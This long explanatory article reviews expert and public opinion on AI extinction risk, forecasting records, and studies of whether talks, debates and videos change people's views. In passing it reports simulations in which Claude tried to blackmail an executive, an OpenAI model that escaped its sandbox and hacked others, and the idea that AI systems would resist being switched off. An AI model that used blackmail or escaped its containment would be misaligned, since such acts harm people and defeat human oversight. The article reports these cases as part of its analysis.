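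Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see systems before release, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to take such jobs. Many people at these companies are uneasy about the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing it if necessary.

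### Experts are more hopeful than the public

Pew found that AI experts were less gloomy about AI than the US public, which might surprise someone who knows experts only from alarming talks. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, all surveyed between August and October 2024.

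| View | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| I am highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
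| I am highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Experts and the public differed most about personal benefit and work, and nearly agreed about errors, bias, control and regulation. Only about one in ten in each group expected AI to be good for elections. The experts were sometimes less hopeful than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

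Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, including some on policy, social science and ethics. McClain and colleagues say the results represent only the experts who responded. Those experts' views differed by gender and workplace. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. A conference that invites mostly men from companies is therefore likely to sound more optimistic than one that invites mostly women from universities.

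People can be hopeful about AI and still take the risk of extinction seriously. A surgeon may recommend an operation that kills one patient in twenty because the other nineteen do much better with it. Unlike people exposed to the risk from AI, though, the patient can refuse.

### Why leading researchers disagree

Hinton and Bengio's newest argument is about the speed of AI progress. DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) reports that they were among 22 scholars behind a warning from a University of Cambridge programme that a year of AI progress could shrink to five weeks as AI takes over more of the work of developing AI. At that pace, about ten times today's, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety review as it now does in two and a half years. Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) describes the same fear, that people will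 have to act before the process starts.

Both men have also changed their minds about what to do. Hinton used to talk about keeping AI under human control. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that this would not work with machines much smarter than people, and that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. A baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Bengio has widened his Scientist AI proposal to allow for agents.

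LeCun disagrees at an earlier step, because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In lectures he has compared the amount of data they are trained on with the amount a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. The child learned from seeing and touching things, which LeCun thinks text can't replace. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that trains "world models", meant to predict what will happen in a physical environment.

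In 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. But the loss-of-control argument does not depend on AI wanting to dominate. The comparison with jet engines is stronger, but it assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, which Yudkowsky denies.

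Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who joined LeCun against Bengio at the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, doubts that good test scores mean a machine understands as people do. She has also argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not misread a request for paper clips. The usual reply is that it could fully understand the request and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded.

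Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* records a conversation between Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. In one example, a chatbot played rock-paper-scissors and typed its choice first. It lost every round, then suggested that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. It had missed that its opponent could see each choice before answering. Such examples go out of date quickly, though, as Choi's did.

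Narayanan's main argument, made with Sayash Kapoor, is that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, that will change a great deal but only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it. This argument does not depend on chatbots being foolish. They argue that the danger depends more on how much power people give AI than on how intelligent it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that a disappointing new model is no reason to accept their view.

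They contrast this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within months. The main dispute is whether slow adoption would protect anyone. Hospitals and banks may take decades to adopt AI, but an AI company could hand its own research to AI much sooner.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to its basic concepts. According to Intelligibberish, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off. But unfamiliarity can't explain the views of LeCun, Mitchell or Narayanan, who have debated these arguments for years. LeCun's view of language models also has support among AI researchers. In a survey of 475 members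 of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence.

### Which experts for which claims?

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He knew as much as anyone about how neural networks recognise images, but he could learn little from that about how radiologists spend their day or how hospitals hire. Bolt reports that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about jobs.

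People who build neural networks are the right experts on how the networks learn and what they can do now. Computer security experts are better placed to judge whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer, and economists and hospital managers to judge whether hospitals will employ fewer nurses. Whether Yudkowsky's proposed ban on large training runs could work depends on what governments would agree to and enforce. An extinction forecast draws on all of these subjects, and nobody is an expert in every one.

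Even specialists in the relevant field may disagree. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) covers foreign policy experts' expectations for 2035. The experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the most capable AI.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

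Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI had reached 94% by September.

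Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly fast, came closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is less favorable to the optimists. The website tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Part of the difference is in the scoring, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd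 would treat it as nearly right. The prominent predictions the ledger tracks are also likely to be bolder than average.

Todd was assessing his own work along with everyone else's, and much of his evidence comes from tests and company revenue. By his account, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. People who thought the world would change slowly were therefore fairly accurate over those 18 months, even though AI itself clearly improved faster than some had predicted.

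### Why a good record does not settle extinction

Suppose that Ann gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and thinks that extinction would then be 2% likely. Ben gives it only a 30% chance of arriving, but thinks that extinction would then be 50% likely. Their overall estimates are:

Ann: 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%

Ben: 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

If superintelligence arrives in 2035, Ann will have forecast AI's capabilities better than Ben. But she will then put the chance of extinction at 2% and Ben will put it at 50%, so they will disagree more than before. Her success is no evidence about whose estimate is right, because the risk depends on what goals the system has, who can stop it and whether anyone tries in time.

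Forecasters also improve by learning where they went wrong. They have had hundreds of chances to do this with test scores and revenue, but nobody can build a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

A poor record of forecasting AI capabilities can still weaken one reason for thinking the risk is low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters who gave a low number because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it, but that reason doesn't apply to those who expected people to keep control of even very capable AI.

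## Do talks, debates and articles change people's minds?

People often rate AI as more dangerous right after hearing or reading a warning about it. Most of the measured changes are modest, though, and a well-known public debate on the subject moved its audience slightly the other way. Nearly all of the evidence comes from answers people gave within minutes, so it is a poor guide to what they believed a month later.

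### A talk at Harvard

The most direct test took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may be better at working out what people value.

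Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

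Each answer was counted as the middle of its range, so "40–60%" became 50%. Among the 89 people, the mean estimate rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, while the median rose by 20 points, from 50% to 70%.

A median can jump when one person changes their answer. Suppose five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70%. The median, the third answer, is 50%, and the mean is 54%. If one person moves from 50% to 70%, the median jumps to 70% but the mean rises only to 58%. At Harvard the median could not rise by six points, because with 89 people it had to be the midpoint of one of the seven ranges. It could only stay the same or jump to another midpoint, and a few people near the middle could make it jump by changing their answers.

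Of the 89 listeners in the study, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. The abstract gives the median but not the mean, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the typical listener raised their estimate by 20 points.

Who moved depended a good deal on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Same answer | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
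| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all about the subject, and moved up.)

Of the ten experts in the bottom row, two became less worried and eight did not change. Kestin and Soares had asked people how much they had heard or read about arguments that AI could threaten humanity, and they counted as experts those who claimed to know the arguments very well. A philosopher or a keen reader of blogs could therefore qualify without ever having trained a neural network. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but they admit that the group is too small to support much. Another possible explanation is that most of the experts did not change their minds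 because they had already heard the arguments.

Attendees also answered the question about familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might well decide they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

### What does "3,734 to 1" mean?

Kestin and Soares report that the upward shift has a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. One hypothesis here is that people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down, like a fair coin. The other is that they go up with a probability of 29/35, or about 83%. The ratio for 29 moves up and six down is

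(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. Nobody predicted before the event that 83% of the changes would be upward. Kestin and Soares took that figure from the answers, so the second hypothesis fits the data as well as any such hypothesis can. A ratio calculated this way can never be below 1, so it can never favour the fair coin.

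Two experts changed their minds and both moved down, so the best-fitting hypothesis is the odd one that experts who change their minds always move down. It has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 over an equal chance of moving up or down. Two tails in two tosses would be equally strong evidence that a coin never lands heads.

A fairer method is to average over every possible true rate from 0 to 100%. This lowers the ratio to about 588 to 1 for the whole audience. For the people who knew a little, where nine moved up and none moved down, it falls from 512 to about 51. For the experts, it falls from 4 to about 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

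Even 588 to 1 is strong evidence that something other than luck made the changes lean upward, but it doesn't show what. The same pattern could appear because an argument convinced people or because they wanted to be polite to the speaker.

### How much can one evening prove?

Kestin and Soares list most of the study's weaknesses themselves. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume that companies would continue unimpeded. A talk that persuades this audience may not persuade people who wouldn't choose to attend.

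There was no control group. If Kestin had been able to send half of the audience to a talk about black holes first and question everyone again afterwards, comparing the two halves would have shown the effect of the AI talk. Without that comparison, some of the rise could have come from thinking about the question for an hour, or from guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. The answers were anonymous, which helps with the second problem but doesn't remove it.

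Forty people answered beforehand but not afterwards, so nobody knows whether they changed their minds. If none of them did, the share of people who moved up would be 29 out of 129, or 22%, instead of 33%. The ranges are also coarse. A move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point change, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. His involvement is no reason to suspect the numbers, and the study is open about its methods, but a researcher with no stake in the talk might have reported the mean first.

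The event also made people more confident in their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known only a little. People who changed their estimate also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that listeners were revising their beliefs and not just getting confused. That may be so, but a fluent speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right.

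Views on policy had less room to change, because 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement. Afterwards 96% agreed, though the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

### The Munk Debate

In Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. The audience voted before and after the debate. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% backed the motion at the start, 33% rejected it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

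The final tally was 64% to 36%. Some accounts give 61% to 39%, the figures shown at the end of the debate video, but the organiser later corrected them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of −3% and LeCun and Mitchell's side as the winner, which fits the corrected figures.

A notice from Munk Debates described this as "only 3 percent" of the audience changing their opinions, but a swing measures only the net change. If ten people in every hundred had switched from yes to no and seven had switched from no to yes, 17 would have changed their minds and the swing would still be three points. Kestin and Soares could match each person's answers at Harvard, where six people moved against the overall shift, but nobody can match the answers from Toronto.

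The swing may be noise. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and the number who did is unknown. Those who replied were not a random sample of the audience, and even a random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about three points either way.

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and admitted to being "heavily biased", still thought the sceptics had come across well. One of his guesses was that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the risk made LeCun, who granted that a superintelligence was possible, look like the moderate, so people who were unsure could settle on his position. A commenter thought Mitchell's confidence had helped her own case. Neither had data on why people voted as they did.

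The Harvard talk and the Toronto debate differed in too many ways besides format for us to conclude that a talk with one main speaker raises fear and a debate between equals cancels it out. The Toronto audience could only vote yes or no, so a person who went from thinking disaster barely possible to thinking it quite likely might have voted yes both times. The debate also took place nearly three years before the Harvard talk, when AI could do far less.

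Some other evidence suggests that counterarguments matter. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts. When people saw arguments for the risk together with replies to them, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without the replies, people were slightly more likely to raise their estimate, and the average rise was 1.3%. Starting estimates and the amount of change also differed depending on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or a row of buttons. This is a reason not to compare Harvard's six points, which came from buttons, with a figure from a study that used another way of entering answers.

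### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI coverage often object to wording that gives machines human traits, arguing that people who read that a model "thinks" or "decides" will overrate what it can do and perhaps fear it more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science.

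Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of articles, seven or eight pages long. Two of the five packets explained language models and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Within each pair, only the wording differed. For example, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Hou and colleagues changed verbs that suggest a human activity and sentences that present the AI as the one acting, so "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being used to produce content".

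They compared the packets on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether machines will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people could lose control of AI. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 measures. On the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, the evidence was too weak to favour either conclusion.

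Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is also a likelihood ratio, but it is averaged over a range of possible effects, whereas the Harvard ratio was based on only the best-fitting one. This means a Bayes factor can provide evidence for "no effect". The data on fear of losing control were about seven times more likely if wording made no difference than if it did.

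The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from one sitting, but weak evidence against a small one. For language models alone, seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect. When the researchers reran the analysis assuming any effects would be half as large, only two did, and most of the rest became inconclusive. Reading every day for ten years that AI "wants" and "knows" things may also affect people in ways that an experiment this short could not detect.

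### What a packet of warnings did

The researchers gave the fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", to 97 of the 815. They included it to check that reading articles in a single session could change anyone's views at all. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, the Times story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

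After reading it, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and their average rating fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, from 2.25 to 1.85. Their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32, from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37 respectively. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence that something changed, so even a small change can have a very large one. The 0.40 fall is a tenth of the scale's four-point range.

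Comparing the warnings with the other packets is more informative, because the readers of those packets serve as the control group that Harvard lacked. On average, the neutral articles raised opinions of AI's effect on society by about 0.10 points and faith in testing by nearly 0.19. Compared with the neutral articles, the warnings lowered both by about half a point, or an eighth of the scale. Hou and colleagues treat an effect of that size as small but meaningful.

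The result for loss of control is harder to interpret because the researchers, to avoid repetition, used different statements before and after, and the later ones were stronger. It is easier to agree that people may rely on AI too much than that they may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect with stronger statements. This included the group that had read the warnings, though Hou and colleagues found the evidence for a change in that group inconclusive.

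But agreement fell least among those readers, by 0.14, compared with about 0.35 for the language model packets and 0.72 for the recommendation packets. This suggests that the warnings made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, but the finding is tentative because the researchers did not test that comparison.

The warnings had little effect on people's views about jobs or about who should take the blame for harm. This makes it less likely that the packet simply made people more negative about AI in general.

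After reading the warnings, people also used more human-like language when asked to describe a picture of someone chatting with an AI. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is below their usual threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence.

Other research finds that the slant of an article matters. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,150 people in Germany a newspaper article, only a headline and a few sentences long, that was either for or against robots working beside people in factories. The two groups then judged the robots' risks, benefits and value differently. This result may not carry over to superintelligence, because people may have firmer views about one topic than the other.

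### Which warnings do people choose?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find messages about AI that would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

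Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children were also near the top. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

The method is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important, but for the same reason it can't show whether any of them works. Someone alarmed by all 18 messages would still have had to pick a least compelling one 15 times, and so would someone who didn't care about any of them. Nobody measured people's beliefs before and after, or whether they signed anything. So the result doesn't contradict Harvard's, because a talk about extinction can raise people's estimate of the risk even if they would sooner sign a petition about jobs.

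Three messages is also a small sample of a theme. In the mental health group, one line about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme matters more than wording, but a different set of three lines about extinction could have done somewhat better or worse.

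In the detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, which reproduces the ranking, overstates the pattern by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Jobs ranked first, but people in focus groups seldom saw losing work to AI as a political matter, even though they cared a great deal about it. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

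Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have little effect. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test did not check any of them. A footnote addresses a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and did affect public opinion. They argue that destruction on that scale was not abstract to viewers in 1983, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War.

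The people behind the test work in advocacy and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which ran the survey research they draw on, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They openly want to build public demand for AI regulation, which gave them a reason to hope that some theme would move the public. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish for that theme to come last, and they expected the finding to surprise other people who worry about AI.

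A speaker can combine several themes, though. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions with a dial as they listened. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moving on to newer ones, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophes. Engagious says that this worked with men and women on both sides. Focus groups are small, and a dial records immediate reactions, which may have little to do with what people think the next day. The order also relies on concern about present problems adding to concern about future ones instead of reducing it, which other researchers have tested separately.

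### Does the change last?

Nobody followed up later with the Harvard audience, Hou's readers or the people who took the message test. The Toronto vote comes closest to a delayed measurement, but only because the equipment failed and people had to answer by email later.

Research on other political subjects gives some idea of how long such a gain might last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If Harvard's gain of 6.4 points faded at that rate, about two and a half points would be left by mid-April.

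That is only a rough guide. The chatbot answered each person's own objections, and in the same research, conversation persuaded people considerably more than a written message did. A talk is somewhere between the two, since most people in the audience just listen. But someone who attends a talk may then buy the book, argue about it with friends or start to notice news stories on the subject, and any of these could sustain or strengthen the effect.

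A follow-up would need a comparison group more than the original survey did. Within a month, a new model, a scandal or a fall in the stock market could change what people think about AI, whether or not they heard the talk. To separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the news, researchers would also have to question similar people who had missed it.

### Worry and understanding

None of these studies measured whether people understood AI better afterwards. At Harvard, people rated their own familiarity and confidence, but people can overestimate their knowledge, as daily users did in the Rutgers survey.

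Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring what people learned. Their readers took a nine-question test on the articles, including what "goal drift" means (an AI's objectives gradually moving away from their original purpose). But the test was meant to catch people who hadn't read properly, so anyone who got fewer than seven right was dropped from the analysis. Nobody took it before reading either, so the results can't show what people learned. Of the 200 people who read about language models in plain wording, 38 failed, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version. Chance could explain that gap, but it would be worth checking whether human-like wording such as "the model thinks" makes an explanation easier to follow, even if it is less accurate.

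The study lost only three of the 100 people who read the articles warning about AI. The rest understood the articles well enough to answer questions about them, so their change of view didn't come from skimming the headlines. This doesn't show whether they knew any more about how a neural network works.

Even a careful listener can easily misunderstand a forecast. In his summary of the Munk Debate, von Wendt gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio explained in the comments that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt misunderstood even though he knew the subject well, had watched the debate closely and was on Bengio's side. A survey measuring only how worried he was would not have detected the mistake.

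A warning can also lower people's trust without making them more confident about when trust is justified. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied 500 people's views of chatbots as a source of health information. Those who saw a structured explanation of the risks rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who saw none. But they were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. They may still have become better at deciding without noticing it.

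Researchers can measure opinion and knowledge together with a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. They question a representative sample of the public, give people time and material to think an issue through, and then question them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that such polls have often found large changes of opinion and measurable gains in knowledge. They can also bring political opponents closer together on complex policy questions.

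A similar survey on AI risk could ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and whether the argument about loss of control requires a machine that hates people. If people became more worried but still got the last two questions wrong, the speakers would have frightened them without explaining much.

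## What do people see about AI risk in online video and documentaries?

Warnings of extinction make up a small part of what people watch about AI on TikTok and YouTube. Jokes, visual effects and career advice are far more common. People scrolling on their phones mostly watch what the platform offers them, whereas the audiences at Harvard and in Toronto chose to spend an evening on the subject.

### 25,000 videos

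For *Memes > Doom* (2026), researchers at the newsletter Free Systems collected roughly 25,000 videos posted on the two platforms in 2026, with more than two billion views in total. They searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the results with speech-recognition software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, removed irrelevant videos and labeled which side each remaining video was on, then rechecked those labels under stricter rules and assigned each video a topic. The researchers used hand-checked samples to decide how confident a model had to be for its label to count.

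They call the two sides "adopters" and "resisters", because many of the positive videos show someone using AI but don't argue for it. Adopters outnumbered resisters by about three to one. The topic shares below are weighted by reach, so a video with a million views counts a thousand times as much as one with a thousand.

| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft from artists | 22% |
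| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

If one video in four resists AI and 8% of that quarter is about existential risk, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the two groups together. This figure is rough because the 8% is a share of views, while the three-to-one ratio may be a count of videos. If videos resisting AI averaged twice as many views as the others, the ratio by views would be three to two, and existential risk would account for 3.2%. Even 2% of two billion views would be 40 million, though a view may last only a few seconds.

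The most popular videos of this kind often show Hinton or another well-known figure giving an opinion, or summarise what such people think. So even on platforms where anyone can post, people tend to hear about extinction from the same few experts who appear in the news and in TED talks. One of the Hinton videos is titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", which doesn't specify what will change. Film villains also appear, as in a TikTok about Anthropic's Mythos model that used images of Ultron, the murderous robot from the *Avengers* films.

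The largest group of resisters is artists and their supporters, who accuse AI companies of stealing creative work, organise under hashtags such as #stopAIart and coordinate requests to take AI content down. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include this theme among the six in their message test. In videos about lost jobs, creators often describe their own work disappearing and name someone to blame, such as Mark Zuckerberg.

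### Do views show what people think?

The researchers point out that the three-to-one ratio doesn't mean the public likes AI. One reader of the study objected to counting memes as support, since a person can laugh at an AI-generated dancing panda and still dislike or fear the technology. Memes and effects are 43% of the adopters' share, so leaving them out would reduce the ratio to about 1.7 to one. If the original ratio also holds for views, existential risk would then rise to about 3% of the remainder.

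Another reader pointed out that the models had classified how creators felt, not how audiences responded. A video with two million views and hundreds of comments complaining about "AI slop" still counts as adoption. Platforms also show people videos they never asked for, and some people watch videos because they hate them. By this argument, the ratio may mostly show which videos are cheap and profitable to make. That would help explain how the ratio can coexist with Pew's finding that far more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it.

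The keywords also shaped the sample. Searching for words of praise or complaint will find opinionated videos but may miss a calm lecture on how neural networks learn. Using more positive keywords than negative ones could also raise the ratio by itself.

Total views also don't show how viewing is distributed among people. If videos about existential risk make up 2% of all viewing, they could be one in every fifty videos that each person watches, or half of what one person in 25 watches and none of what the other 24 watch. The actual distribution is probably somewhere between the two, and a small group may be seeing a lot of these videos, because platforms recommend more of what people have already watched.

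### Who counts as an expert on YouTube?

Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, is building a larger collection that may address some of these objections. According to the university, it covers more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI posted between 2019 and 2025, including several years before ChatGPT and the boom that followed. Law wants to know what information about AI is available on YouTube, who people treat as experts, how those experts explain AI, and how users interact with them.

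The data include images from the videos, transcripts and viewers' comments. The comments are the most relevant to the objection about audiences because they could show whether people believed an explanation, argued with it or made fun of it, though only for viewers who wrote one. Law and a research assistant are labelling a small sample by hand to help software classify the rest.

Law's early impression is that the videos vary enormously. Some explain machine learning, others explain how to start a business with AI, and some of the explainers are entirely AI-generated. Companies that develop AI, such as Google, also produce explainers. Law sees a possible conflict of interest there, since the same video can teach people about AI, advertise a product and influence whether they think the government should regulate AI. For example, a Google video may accurately explain how a network learns but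 leave out the arguments for regulation.

Viewers may treat a presenter as an expert because of a university post, a large following or good audio, whether or not the presenter is one. Free Systems' results suggest that fame matters a lot for videos about extinction. Law's project could show whether it also matters for ordinary explainers.

### What does a minute of attention cost?

People who donate to AI safety work have paid for many of the videos about its risks, but they seldom publish figures on what the money achieved. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a way to compare YouTube channels. GiveWell is an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. The proposal is the work of two people and not a standard that funders have agreed on. Their formula is:

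views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give the total minutes people watched. The other three are weights for quality, and the result is divided by the videos' cost.

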